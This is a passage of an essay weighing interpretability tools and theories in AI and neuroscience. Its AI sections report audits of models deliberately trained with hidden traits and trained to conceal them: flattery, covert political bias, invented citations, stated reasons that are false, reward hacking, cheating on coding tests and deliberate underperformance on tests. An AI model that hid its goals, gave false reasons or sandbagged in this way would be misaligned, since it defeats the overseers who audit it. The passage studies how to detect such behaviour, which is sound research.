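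2. Run both on one prompt. Wherever the stand-in's activity differs from the model's, add the difference back as an "error" that nobody tries to interpret. Copy the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
4. Remove the weak contributions and group features with related meanings by hand.
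5. Test the graph by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin shouldn't change its answer in this way. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two steps.

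Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model they explained, because they chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, and even their successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic also says the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts.

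Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the earlier layers at fixed values, so some of the effects have to match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's final answer, as in the Sacramento case.

In another example, the model had to work out a cosine and multiply it by 5, and the prompt said that a person had got 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from the 4 to a cosine of 0.8, although in its written reasoning the model presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. But the graph couldn't show why the model attended to the suggested answer, because the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too.

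### Finding a hidden rule

Anthropic released a version of circuit tracing for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), which allowed outsiders to test the method. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) compared it with other tools in *Pando*, using models with hidden rules. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as the price and colour of a car. Each copy's rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the ten.

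An AI investigator saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to other inputs. The researchers also trained some models to give the true reasons for their decisions and others to give false ones. Many earlier tests hadn't controlled for whether the model would give its true reasons, so a tool might have seemed useful when asking the model would have worked as well.

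| What the investigator had besides the ten examples | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| No tool, but a search restricted to decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

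Gradients measure how much the answer would change if an input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this idea. Both methods helped by a few percentage points, while autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. When a model's stated reasons were true, asking for them worked better than any of these methods.

The last row comes from an ordinary program that was given the rule's form, a decision tree. It searched for trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among them, without looking inside the model. When models gave false reasons, it did about as well as the best interpretability tool. The engineers who searched a chip for adders had a similar advantage, because they knew what kind of structure to look for.

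Zhong and colleagues also checked what each tool was measuring. The gradient methods distinguished the information that the rule used from the information it ignored, but the autoencoders' output didn't. In some versions, that output mainly reflected which piece of information the autoencoder was applied to. The network contained all ten pieces, as any network given them as input would, but it used only a few.

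The autoencoders and circuit tracing may have been at a disadvantage, because researchers had built the underlying features for the original Gemma model, before anyone trained a rule into it. The investigators also couldn't choose their own experiments. But the rules were far simpler than anything an auditor would want to find in practice. In a further experiment, an AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator, but gained only another one or two points of accuracy, mostly within the margin of error.

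### Finding a hidden trait

The traits in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) are closer to what safety researchers worry about. They include flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests and inventing citations. The researchers trained each of 14 such traits into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the trait.

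With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had a second AI write many opening passages, which the model continued as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Altering the models' activity to make them more honest reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

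The tools that look inside the model did better in some cases. In one group of models, the investigator found one trait, scepticism about AI regulation, in one of 16 attempts by chatting, eight with an autoencoder, and 15 with each of two of the prompting tools. In another case, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming competitions. This was a good clue that the model cheats on coding tests, but the investigator didn't follow it up. So a tool sometimes scores low because the investigator doesn't use what it finds.

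The investigators' success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained in the trait. In the easiest group, which had learned the trait from documents describing it, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on average across the tools. In the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, they succeeded 22.2% of the time. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that results on planted traits depend strongly on the training method. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether success with planted traits carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

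Some test models do not reliably show the trait they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its trait in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to bring it out, and far more often than an unaltered Qwen 3 14B. Only seven passed, and an investigator can hardly be expected to find a trait that seldom appears. However, AuditBench's main results come from Llama models, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of those showed their trait more than the original Llama model did.

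### Explanations in plain language

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a snapshot of the model's activity into a short text, and the other learns to turn that text back into the activity. Training rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original. After training, the reconstructions explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the activity.

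The tool helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for a cause in the training data. They found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

The texts also supported an earlier finding from circuit tracing. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for "rabbit" before it starts the second line. The new tool indicated the same kind of planning in Opus 4.6. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, converted the edited text back into activity, and used the difference to alter the model. The rhyme changed about half the time.

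They then tried the tool on a model with a planted goal, which was to exploit known faults in the program that scored its answers during training. AI investigators with the tool could find this goal without seeing any training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't help them. Investigators that could search only the early training data also did well without the tool, because that data contained documents describing the faults.

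The texts often contain false details. For example, one named a particular Korean chronicle when the passage was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that book. Accurate reconstruction doesn't prevent such errors. If the two copies always used the chronicle's title to stand for Korean history, the second could recover the activity perfectly from a false statement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a successful reconstruction shows that the text carries enough information, but not that the text is true.

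An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports the worry. It tested whether the texts reveal that a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. A simple linear probe could find this information in the model's activity, but AI monitors that read the texts recovered little of it.

Within months, researchers tried to fix the tool. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that ordinary training made the texts more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Training with a different goal kept the texts useful and slowed the increase in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced the number of false claims in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, but found that long training can make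 the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

### What interpretability should aim for

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "ambitious" interpretability, which works towards a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which works on measurable tasks related to safety.

Lindsey and colleagues state the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering how language models work. They compare their tools to early microscopes, think people should judge the tools by the discoveries they make possible, and see their current failures as a guide to what to build next. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) also describe a programme in *Unboxing the Black Box* that starts with small components and builds up to a comprehensive understanding, but say most research so far has addressed only fragments of it.

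Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a narrower case for their tool. They recommend using it to suggest hypotheses during an audit, then checking those hypotheses by other means. Several people, including Jack Lindsey, worked on both this project and the circuit tracing one, so researchers aren't neatly divided between the two aims.

Both theorists and people who have tested the tools have raised doubts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that large improvements will need substantially new methods. Suzuki and Wang recommend partial explanations on the basis of their theorem. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current methods are good enough to catch the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

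For now, the evidence favours the narrower aim of answering specific questions. The clearest successes did this and had an independent check, which for the Russian replies was the faulty training data. A complete explanation of a language model is still far off, because AI agents struggle to describe circuits with two parts. That could change quickly, since the agents are improving and can work on thousands of circuits at once. The microscope comparison is a fair defence of exploratory work, but early microscopists could also check their instruments on things they had already seen. Circuit tracing did poorly on a comparable test, the hidden decision trees.

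To be useful for the narrower aim, a tool that looks inside a model has to work better than simpler ways of answering the same question. In AuditBench, prompting usually worked better than these tools. But prompting may fail when a model hides its abilities on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which investigators who could see only the models' responses could not identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

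## What a new theory would have to supply

Investigators benefit a great deal from knowing what kind of thing they are looking for, such as an adder on a chip or a decision tree in a language model. People who say that neuroscience or interpretability "needs more theory" are usually asking for this kind of guidance, but the phrase is so vague that almost anyone can agree with it.

### Four jobs for a theory

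A theory could help researchers choose the right variables. The networks that multiply looked messy until someone described them in terms of logarithms. Sparse autoencoders produce different features on different runs, partly because nobody has an independent reason to prefer one way of dividing up a network's activity.

A new theory could also shorten searches by narrowing the hypotheses. Finding the one special set of five among 302 parts could take 642 years at one test a second. If a theory implied that all five belonged to a particular group of 20, there would be only 15,504 sets to test, which would take a little over four hours.

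When several hypotheses fit the data, researchers need an experiment for which the hypotheses predict different results. The tiny XOR network could be consistently read as logic gates in 45,543 ways. If every experiment could eliminate half of the remaining readings, 16 experiments would be enough. But some readings may predict the same result for every possible experiment. No theory could separate those readings, though it could explain why the choice between them doesn't matter.

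Finally, a theory could give researchers a reason to stop. An experimenter who has found a minimal set of six parts can't tell from the usual checks that a set of five exists, but someone who knew what the system needed would notice that one of the six was unaccounted for. The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience* sets a much higher bar for finishing the whole field: knowledge about the brain would have to be finite, and we would need both access to it and the means to understand it. It seems more reasonable to look for a stopping point in explaining one ability of one animal.

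### The ring model of head direction

Neuroscience has at least one theory that met most of these requirements. In 1984, James Ranck came across cells in rats that fire when the animal's head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is. Each cell has its own preferred direction, and the cells keep working for a while in the dark. In the mid-1990s several groups, including William Skaggs and colleagues in 1995 and Kechen Zhang in 1996, proposed similar circuits to explain this behavior.

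In these models, the cells form an imaginary ring, arranged by preferred direction. Cells with similar directions excite each other, and cells with very different directions inhibit each other. Each cell's activity r follows the same equation:

τ·drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼrⱼ + inputᵢ)

Here τ sets how quickly the cell responds, f turns negative totals into zero, and the connection wᵢⱼ between two cells depends only on the angle between their preferred directions.

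A ring of eight cells is enough to show what this does. Suppose each cell excites itself and its two neighbours with a strength of 0.5, inhibits the other five with equal strength, and receives no outside input.

| Preferred direction | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total from the other cells and itself | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
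| Activity at the next step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch of activity around 90° sustains itself, so the circuit stores a heading of 90° even without visual input. A patch with an activity of 2 in both the 45° and 90° cells also sustains itself, as does every blend of the two patterns. Eight cells can therefore store any heading, rather than only eight headings.

To follow the animal's movements, the circuit needs two more sets of cells. Each set copies the patch of activity and sends it back shifted slightly to one side. One set is more active when the animal turns left and the other when it turns right, so the patch moves round the ring at a speed that depends on how fast the animal turns. The circuit thus keeps track of the heading by adding up turns, which is a simple case of path integration. The Transmitter's essay on AI and understanding gives this as an example of what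 makes a theory valuable. A single equation covers both the cells' tuning and path integration, and it is short enough for a person to work through in their head.

In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a patch in the fruit fly. They fixed a fly's head in place under a microscope, let it walk on a floating ball surrounded by a screen, and imaged cells whose branches fill a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. A single patch of activity moved round the doughnut as the fly turned. (The ring in the models was only a way of arranging the cells on paper. In rats, cells that are neighbours on the ring needn't be neighbours in the brain, so finding a ring that anyone could see was a stroke of luck.)

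### What the recordings would have meant without the model

Someone who had never heard of the ring model would still have seen cells tuned to heading in the fly recordings, much as Barlow saw cells tuned to small moving discs, and could have trained a decoder to read the heading from them. But they might well have concluded that each cell responds separately to a landmark at a particular angle. In a well-lit arena with one landmark, that explanation predicts the same recordings as the ring model.

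The ring model shows where to look for a difference:

| Experiment | If each cell follows a landmark separately | If the cells form a ring | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the lights | the patch disappears | the patch stays and follows turns, with growing errors | the patch stayed, followed turns and drifted |
| Show two identical landmarks | two patches | one patch | one patch |
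| Create a second patch artificially | both can remain | one eliminates the other | the original patch disappeared |

The last experiment is from 2017, when Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate cells in another part of the doughnut. The eight-cell ring shows why only one patch survives. If a second patch half as strong appears on the opposite side, the inhibition from the first wipes it out at the next step. (The first one shrinks too, so fuller models include something that restores its height.)

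By 2021, Brad Hulse and colleagues had analysed a detailed wiring map of the region. It contained cells that receive the patch and send it back shifted to one side, and others that shift it to the other side, much as the models required. It also contained strong, widespread inhibition. Without the model, a consistent shift of one place among thousands of connections would have been easy to overlook and hard to interpret. The match isn't perfect, because much of the excitation between neighbours passes through other types of cell, and the map includes several cell types that nobody had predicted.

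The theory doesn't deserve all the credit, since any careful experimenter might have turned off the lights. But an experimenter would have little reason to create a rival patch without some idea of why there should be only one.

The ring is also an unusually easy case. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* points out that theories like this one have worked for simple, well-defined procedures, and path integration only requires adding up velocity. Nobody has an equally precise description of what vision or language involves. People who want a new theory disagree mainly about where to get one for these harder cases.

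### Starting from behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that researchers should study behaviour carefully before they study the circuits that produce it. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can produce different behaviours, so changing a circuit and observing the result isn't enough to explain the brain's part in what an animal does. According to a summary in Scientific American, they think the emphasis on building tools and collecting large neural datasets has led the field astray. In their view, recordings and interventions won't be fruitful until researchers understand natural behaviour in its own right.

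Krakauer's slogan for this is "wings don't fly, birds do". It came up in an interview with the podcast host Jim Rutt, which also covered "filler verbs" such as "involves" and "underlies". A researcher who writes that a brain area underlies memory has usually found a correlation, but the verb makes it sound like an explanation.

Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, compare two ways of studying the barn owl. A researcher can start with the owl's ability to locate a sound in complete darkness and ask what mechanism explains it, or start with neurons in its brainstem that receive signals along fibres of systematically varying lengths and ask what those neurons are a mechanism for.

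Knowing that an animal can locate sounds by comparing when they reach each ear makes the nerve fibres that carry those signals much easier to understand. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier than the right, say by 50 microseconds. If each neuron fires most when signals from both ears arrive together, the neuron that responds best to this sound is the one whose signal from the left ear takes 50 microseconds longer to arrive than its signal from the right. A row of neurons with different delays can turn a difference in time into a position in the brain. The psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed this arrangement in 1948, decades before Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found something very like it in barn owls. Someone who found the fibres without knowing about the ability would have had to guess what the delays were for.

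But animals can solve the same problem in different ways. Gerbils and guinea pigs also use time differences to locate sounds, and recordings from their brains suggest a rather different arrangement. Starting from behaviour is a good way to find what needs explaining and to propose mechanisms, but researchers still have to check those mechanisms in each animal.

### Starting from the brain's own activity

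Poeppel and Adolfi were replying to the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who thinks this programme has the wrong starting point. Neuroscientists took words such as "memory", "imagination" and "emotion" from philosophy and psychology, then looked for their places in the brain. Buzsáki objects that there is "little guarantee that these terms correspond to circumscribed brain mechanisms". He recommends starting with a well-defined pattern in the brain and asking which aspects of behaviour go with it.

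In *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019), Buzsáki argues that brains generate an enormous variety of activity patterns on their own, even before those patterns mean anything to the animal. Some patterns acquire meaning when the animal acts and they turn out to go with particular consequences. On this view, a researcher who presents a stimulus and records the response will learn mostly about correlations that matter to the researcher.

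Head-direction cells give this some support. In 2015, Adrien Peyrache and colleagues in Buzsáki's laboratory recorded them in sleeping mice. Although the animals' heads weren't turning, cells with similar preferred directions still tended to fire together, and cells with opposite ones didn't. The ring's activity evidently has its own organisation, and sensory input mostly steers it.

Poeppel and Adolfi agree that plenty of bad work has linked psychological words to spots on brain scans, but they object to treating evidence from neurons as more real than evidence from behaviour. Studies of many languages, of children and of people with brain injuries support the existence of units such as syllables and phonemes, and researchers can look for the neural counterparts of these units. Poeppel and Adolfi also cite Richard Dawkins's observation that biologists worked out the main principles of genetics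 from outward evidence long before anyone knew what genes were made of.

Their reply seems right about evidence, but they also admit that the units of psychology and neuroscience may not line up at all, and that both may have to change. Physics had to change considerably before it could accommodate chemistry. If psychology and neuroscience change in a similar way, Buzsáki could be right about many of the current terms even if he is wrong that researchers should start from neurons.

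### Explaining how systems learn

Another option is to explain how a system learns without describing most of what it has learned. Lillicrap and Kording recommended this because they doubted that trained systems have short descriptions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is already emerging for artificial networks and proposes calling it "learning mechanics". Researchers know an artificial network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule exactly, so they don't have to infer its equations of motion, and the paper attributes the remaining difficulty to the network's complexity.

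Part of their evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve with pencil and paper, such as the one that computes 6x by multiplying by w₁ and then by w₂. Infinitely many pairs of weights do this. But training adjusts the weights by the following rule:

change in w₁ = rate × w₂ × (6 − w₁w₂)

change in w₂ = rate × w₁ × (6 − w₁w₂)

Multiplying the first line by w₁ and the second by w₂ makes the right-hand sides identical. If the steps are small, w₁² and w₂² therefore grow by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. A network that starts with weights of 0.1 and 0.05 must finish with both very close to √6, or 2.45. That pair also withstands noise best. So a theory of learning can narrow an infinite set of explanations to one without anyone looking inside the trained network.

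The prediction depends on where training began. If the weights start at 1 and 5, the same rule takes them to about 1.2 and 5.0. Researchers can look up the starting weights of an artificial network, but for most brain circuits they don't know the starting point, the learning rule or the objective. A theory of learning for brains would have to supply all three first.

Simon and colleagues want the theory to predict overall quantities, such as how well a network will perform or what its representations will look like on average. They don't expect it to describe everything, because a complete description would be as large as the thing it describes. They compare their programme to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and hope the two will support each other. This seems a sensible division of work, but it leaves a large gap, because an auditor can't use an average over models to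 determine whether a particular model cheats on coding tests.

### Letting biological details narrow the options

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* also tries to narrow the options, but with facts about biology. It argues that a few biological details, combined with the task, restrict which procedures a brain can use, while others merely allow the procedure to run. For example, a computer's finite memory limits which programs it can execute. The chemical treatment of its silicon does not, although the computer couldn't work without it.

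One important detail is that a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and another is that firing costs energy. Suppose two neurons have to convey two independent quantities, a and b, each between −1 and 1. They could each take one:

neuron 1 = a + 1

neuron 2 = b + 1

The added 1 keeps the rates from going below zero. Alternatively, both neurons could carry a mixture of the two quantities:

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2 + √2

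neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2 + √2

Both versions convey the same information, but the mixture needs a larger constant because a and b can be low at the same time. The average total firing is 2 in the first version and about 2.8 in the mixture. A brain that saves energy should therefore give each neuron its own quantity, which a researcher can then read from single cells. This advantage depends on the task, because mixing can use less energy if a and b never take extreme values together.

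This would help with the choice of variables, which sparse autoencoders do not settle. The paper also gives an example in which the details determine which procedure a network uses. An artificial network has to sort four points that form an XOR problem, but a third coordinate also separates them by a distance that can be varied. The network uses that coordinate and needs only two hidden neurons when the distance is large, but solves the XOR problem with four when it is small. The difference is obvious from the individual neurons.

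The paper suggests that ion channels, spikes, dendrites and several other things biologists like to study usually matter less for the choice of procedure, with exceptions. It also concedes that its thesis is "a long way from substantiated", and that researchers often don't know even what the task is in vision. Its best examples come from areas involved in navigation and memory. Still, it makes a definite claim about which details to ignore, and experiments could prove that claim wrong.

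### Doing without the computer

All of these programmes treat brains as systems that compute something, with the partial exception of Buzsáki's. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from a 2026 book, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the comparison with computers is fundamentally wrong. A computer is programmable, meaning that a user can instruct it to do what they want, and nobody can do that to a brain. Evolution doesn't write instructions with a goal in mind, and it doesn't set synapses individually, because the genome contains no map of them. Learning changes synapses, but only through particular biological processes, so a cat can't program itself to play chess.

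Brette thinks neural network models hide this problem. A network of simple on-off neurons can compute any logical function, but somebody has to choose the right weights. Brette compares it to a heap of transistors, which could also compute anything if someone wired it correctly. The modeller treats the weights as settings that stay fixed while the neurons' activity changes, but in a brain the weights change too, as part of the same process.

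In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), Brette made a related complaint about neural codes. A cell may "encode" a stimulus for an experimenter who knows the other experimental conditions, but the rest of the brain doesn't know them. This is close to the distinction between information that researchers can decode and information that the brain uses.

A theorist can accept much of this without giving up computation, as the fly's ring shows. The connections that carry visual information to the ring change within minutes when a fly enters a new scene. In 2019, modellers added an equation for these changes to their models of the ring. The ring still adds up turns, whether or not anyone calls it a computer. Brette's point about programming seems correct, but it counts more against the word "computer" than against models like these.

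Others share his doubts. In *Why the brain is not a computer*, a podcast interview with Chirimuuta, Cooperrider (2026) asks whether the computer analogy, which has produced so much research, also misleads researchers. A December panel, The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), debated whether to use the word "computation" for brain activity at all.

### Behaviour that resists decomposition

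Bence Ölveczky, a Harvard biologist, raises a different possibility in The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026). He began by studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing, and was the senior scientist on the experiments in which birds recovered their songs after losing Nif. In those systems, he could follow signals from one group of cells to the next and see a complicated computation break down into simple steps. He found this satisfying, and it gave him "real intuition".

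Explaining behaviour in terms of parts and their interactions has been far less successful in the cortex. Ölveczky argues that many complex behaviours have resisted this kind of explanation. Researchers may have to accept the complexity of a system whose functions are spread across many areas, and may need a new concept of understanding.

In Ölveczky's research, rats that have learned timed lever presses can still do them without their motor cortex, but rats that lose it beforehand can't learn the task. In *Teacher and performer*, a Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interview about rats that learn a piano-like task, he calls the motor cortex a teacher or tutor and says his group is still asking what it teaches. The group also studies how an animal switches between two solutions to the same problem, one in the cortex and one below it. The question "what does the motor cortex do?" may have no answer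 that holds across these cases.

A system can still be explainable when it is hard to assign jobs to its parts. In 1982, John Hopfield described a network that stores memories as patterns of units that are either +1 or −1. To store one pattern, the network sets the connection between each pair of units to the product of their values. If the pattern is (+, +, −, −) and someone flips the third unit to +, the other units send it a total of −3, which flips it back. To store several patterns, the network adds up their connections. No connection belongs to a single memory, and removing one connection usually weakens all the memories slightly.

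A researcher who asked what each connection does would get nowhere with this network. But a short theory explains it completely. Hopfield defined a quantity he called energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here s stands for the units' values, and the sum covers all pairs of different units. Whenever a unit changes to match its input, E goes down, so the network must eventually stop changing. If it stores only a few patterns and they aren't too similar, it usually settles on the stored pattern nearest to where it started.

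Ölveczky's case is a strong criticism of one kind of explanation, but a weaker reason to change what "understanding" means. If the cortex has something like the energy function in a Hopfield network, an ordinary theory would be enough, and researchers would find it intelligible. If it doesn't, the new concept of understanding has to mean more than predicting well and giving up on explanation. A reasonable test would be whether someone with this new understanding can predict, without a simulation, what an unfamiliar intervention will do.

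### The case for better instruments

Many neuroscientists would answer that theories tend to come after good data. Ranck found head-direction cells without looking for them, and ring models came only later. After the edge of a glass slide happened to cross the screen, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that cells in visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. That discovery led to the idea of a hierarchy of feature detectors, which then inspired the convolutional networks used in computer vision. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre quotes Ölveczky himself as saying that science is often "a product of luck and serendipity".

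Simon and colleagues note that people built steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before much of aerodynamics, and that the theories that followed explained far more than those machines. They use this history to argue that a theory of deep learning is on its way. The same history also suggests that building and measuring things is a good way to get one.

Looking back over the decade of big neuroscience projects, Mineault concludes that people who asked for new tools did well even when their proposed method failed, because they had identified a capability worth having. It is hard to say the same of people who asked for new theories. Kording, whose work with Jonas is often cited as evidence that neuroscience lacks theory, said on the Juan Benet Podcast that he sees most promise in mapping the brain's wiring, including the molecules at every connection, and simulating the brain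 from that map.

Taxpayers presumably fund science for reasons other than scientists' enjoyment of understanding things. The Transmitter's essay notes that the United States spends more than $50 billion a year on its two main science agencies and about $200 million on its arts endowment. If accurate predictions lead to treatments for seizures, most people won't mind if nobody can explain the predictions. The essay's reply is that compressed theories can help explain findings outside the subject they were developed for. For example, psychologists devised a model in which people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold, and it later helped explain why certain neurons in monkeys gradually fire faster before a decision.

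The history supports developing instruments more strongly than waiting for a theory, but it doesn't show that instruments automatically lead to one. Explaining Ranck's cells required someone to ask how a circuit could keep track of direction in the dark, and the chip's complete recordings have never led anyone to the idea of an adder. Retinas and songbirds also suited the existing methods unusually well, because researchers already knew roughly what their circuits were for and could follow a signal through them in order.

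### Empty calls for theory

Anyone can check whether a better microscope works, but a call for a new theory can be too vague to test. For example, "The brain is complex and we need a holistic framework" doesn't rule out any result or suggest any experiment, whereas the ring model ruled out some results and suggested experiments.

In *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*, Kording (2026) criticises the philosophical side of these debates. He argues that people who study how groups of neurons produce behaviour should usually be quietists. Quietists decline to take sides on certain grand philosophical questions, typically because they think the dispute has no substance or that an answer would change nothing. Kording also argues that a recent analysis of the philosophy of NeuroAI, the field that combines neuroscience with AI, "gets it backwards".

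*Use and usability* (2026), a paper about how several fields use the word "representation", describes a long debate over whether representations exist in brains or the word is only a useful way of talking. The paper separates this debate from the question of whether a brain has the structure that a given theory attributes to it, which experiments can answer.

A quietist could work on the fly's ring without deciding whether the patch of activity represents the fly's heading. Either way, the patch survives in the dark, eliminates competing patches and moves when the fly turns. But a dispute over words can also hide a disagreement about experiments. Buzsáki's doubts about "memory" imply that researchers should start by recording spontaneous activity, while Krakauer's position implies that they should start by watching animals. A laboratory choosing where to start therefore has to take a position.
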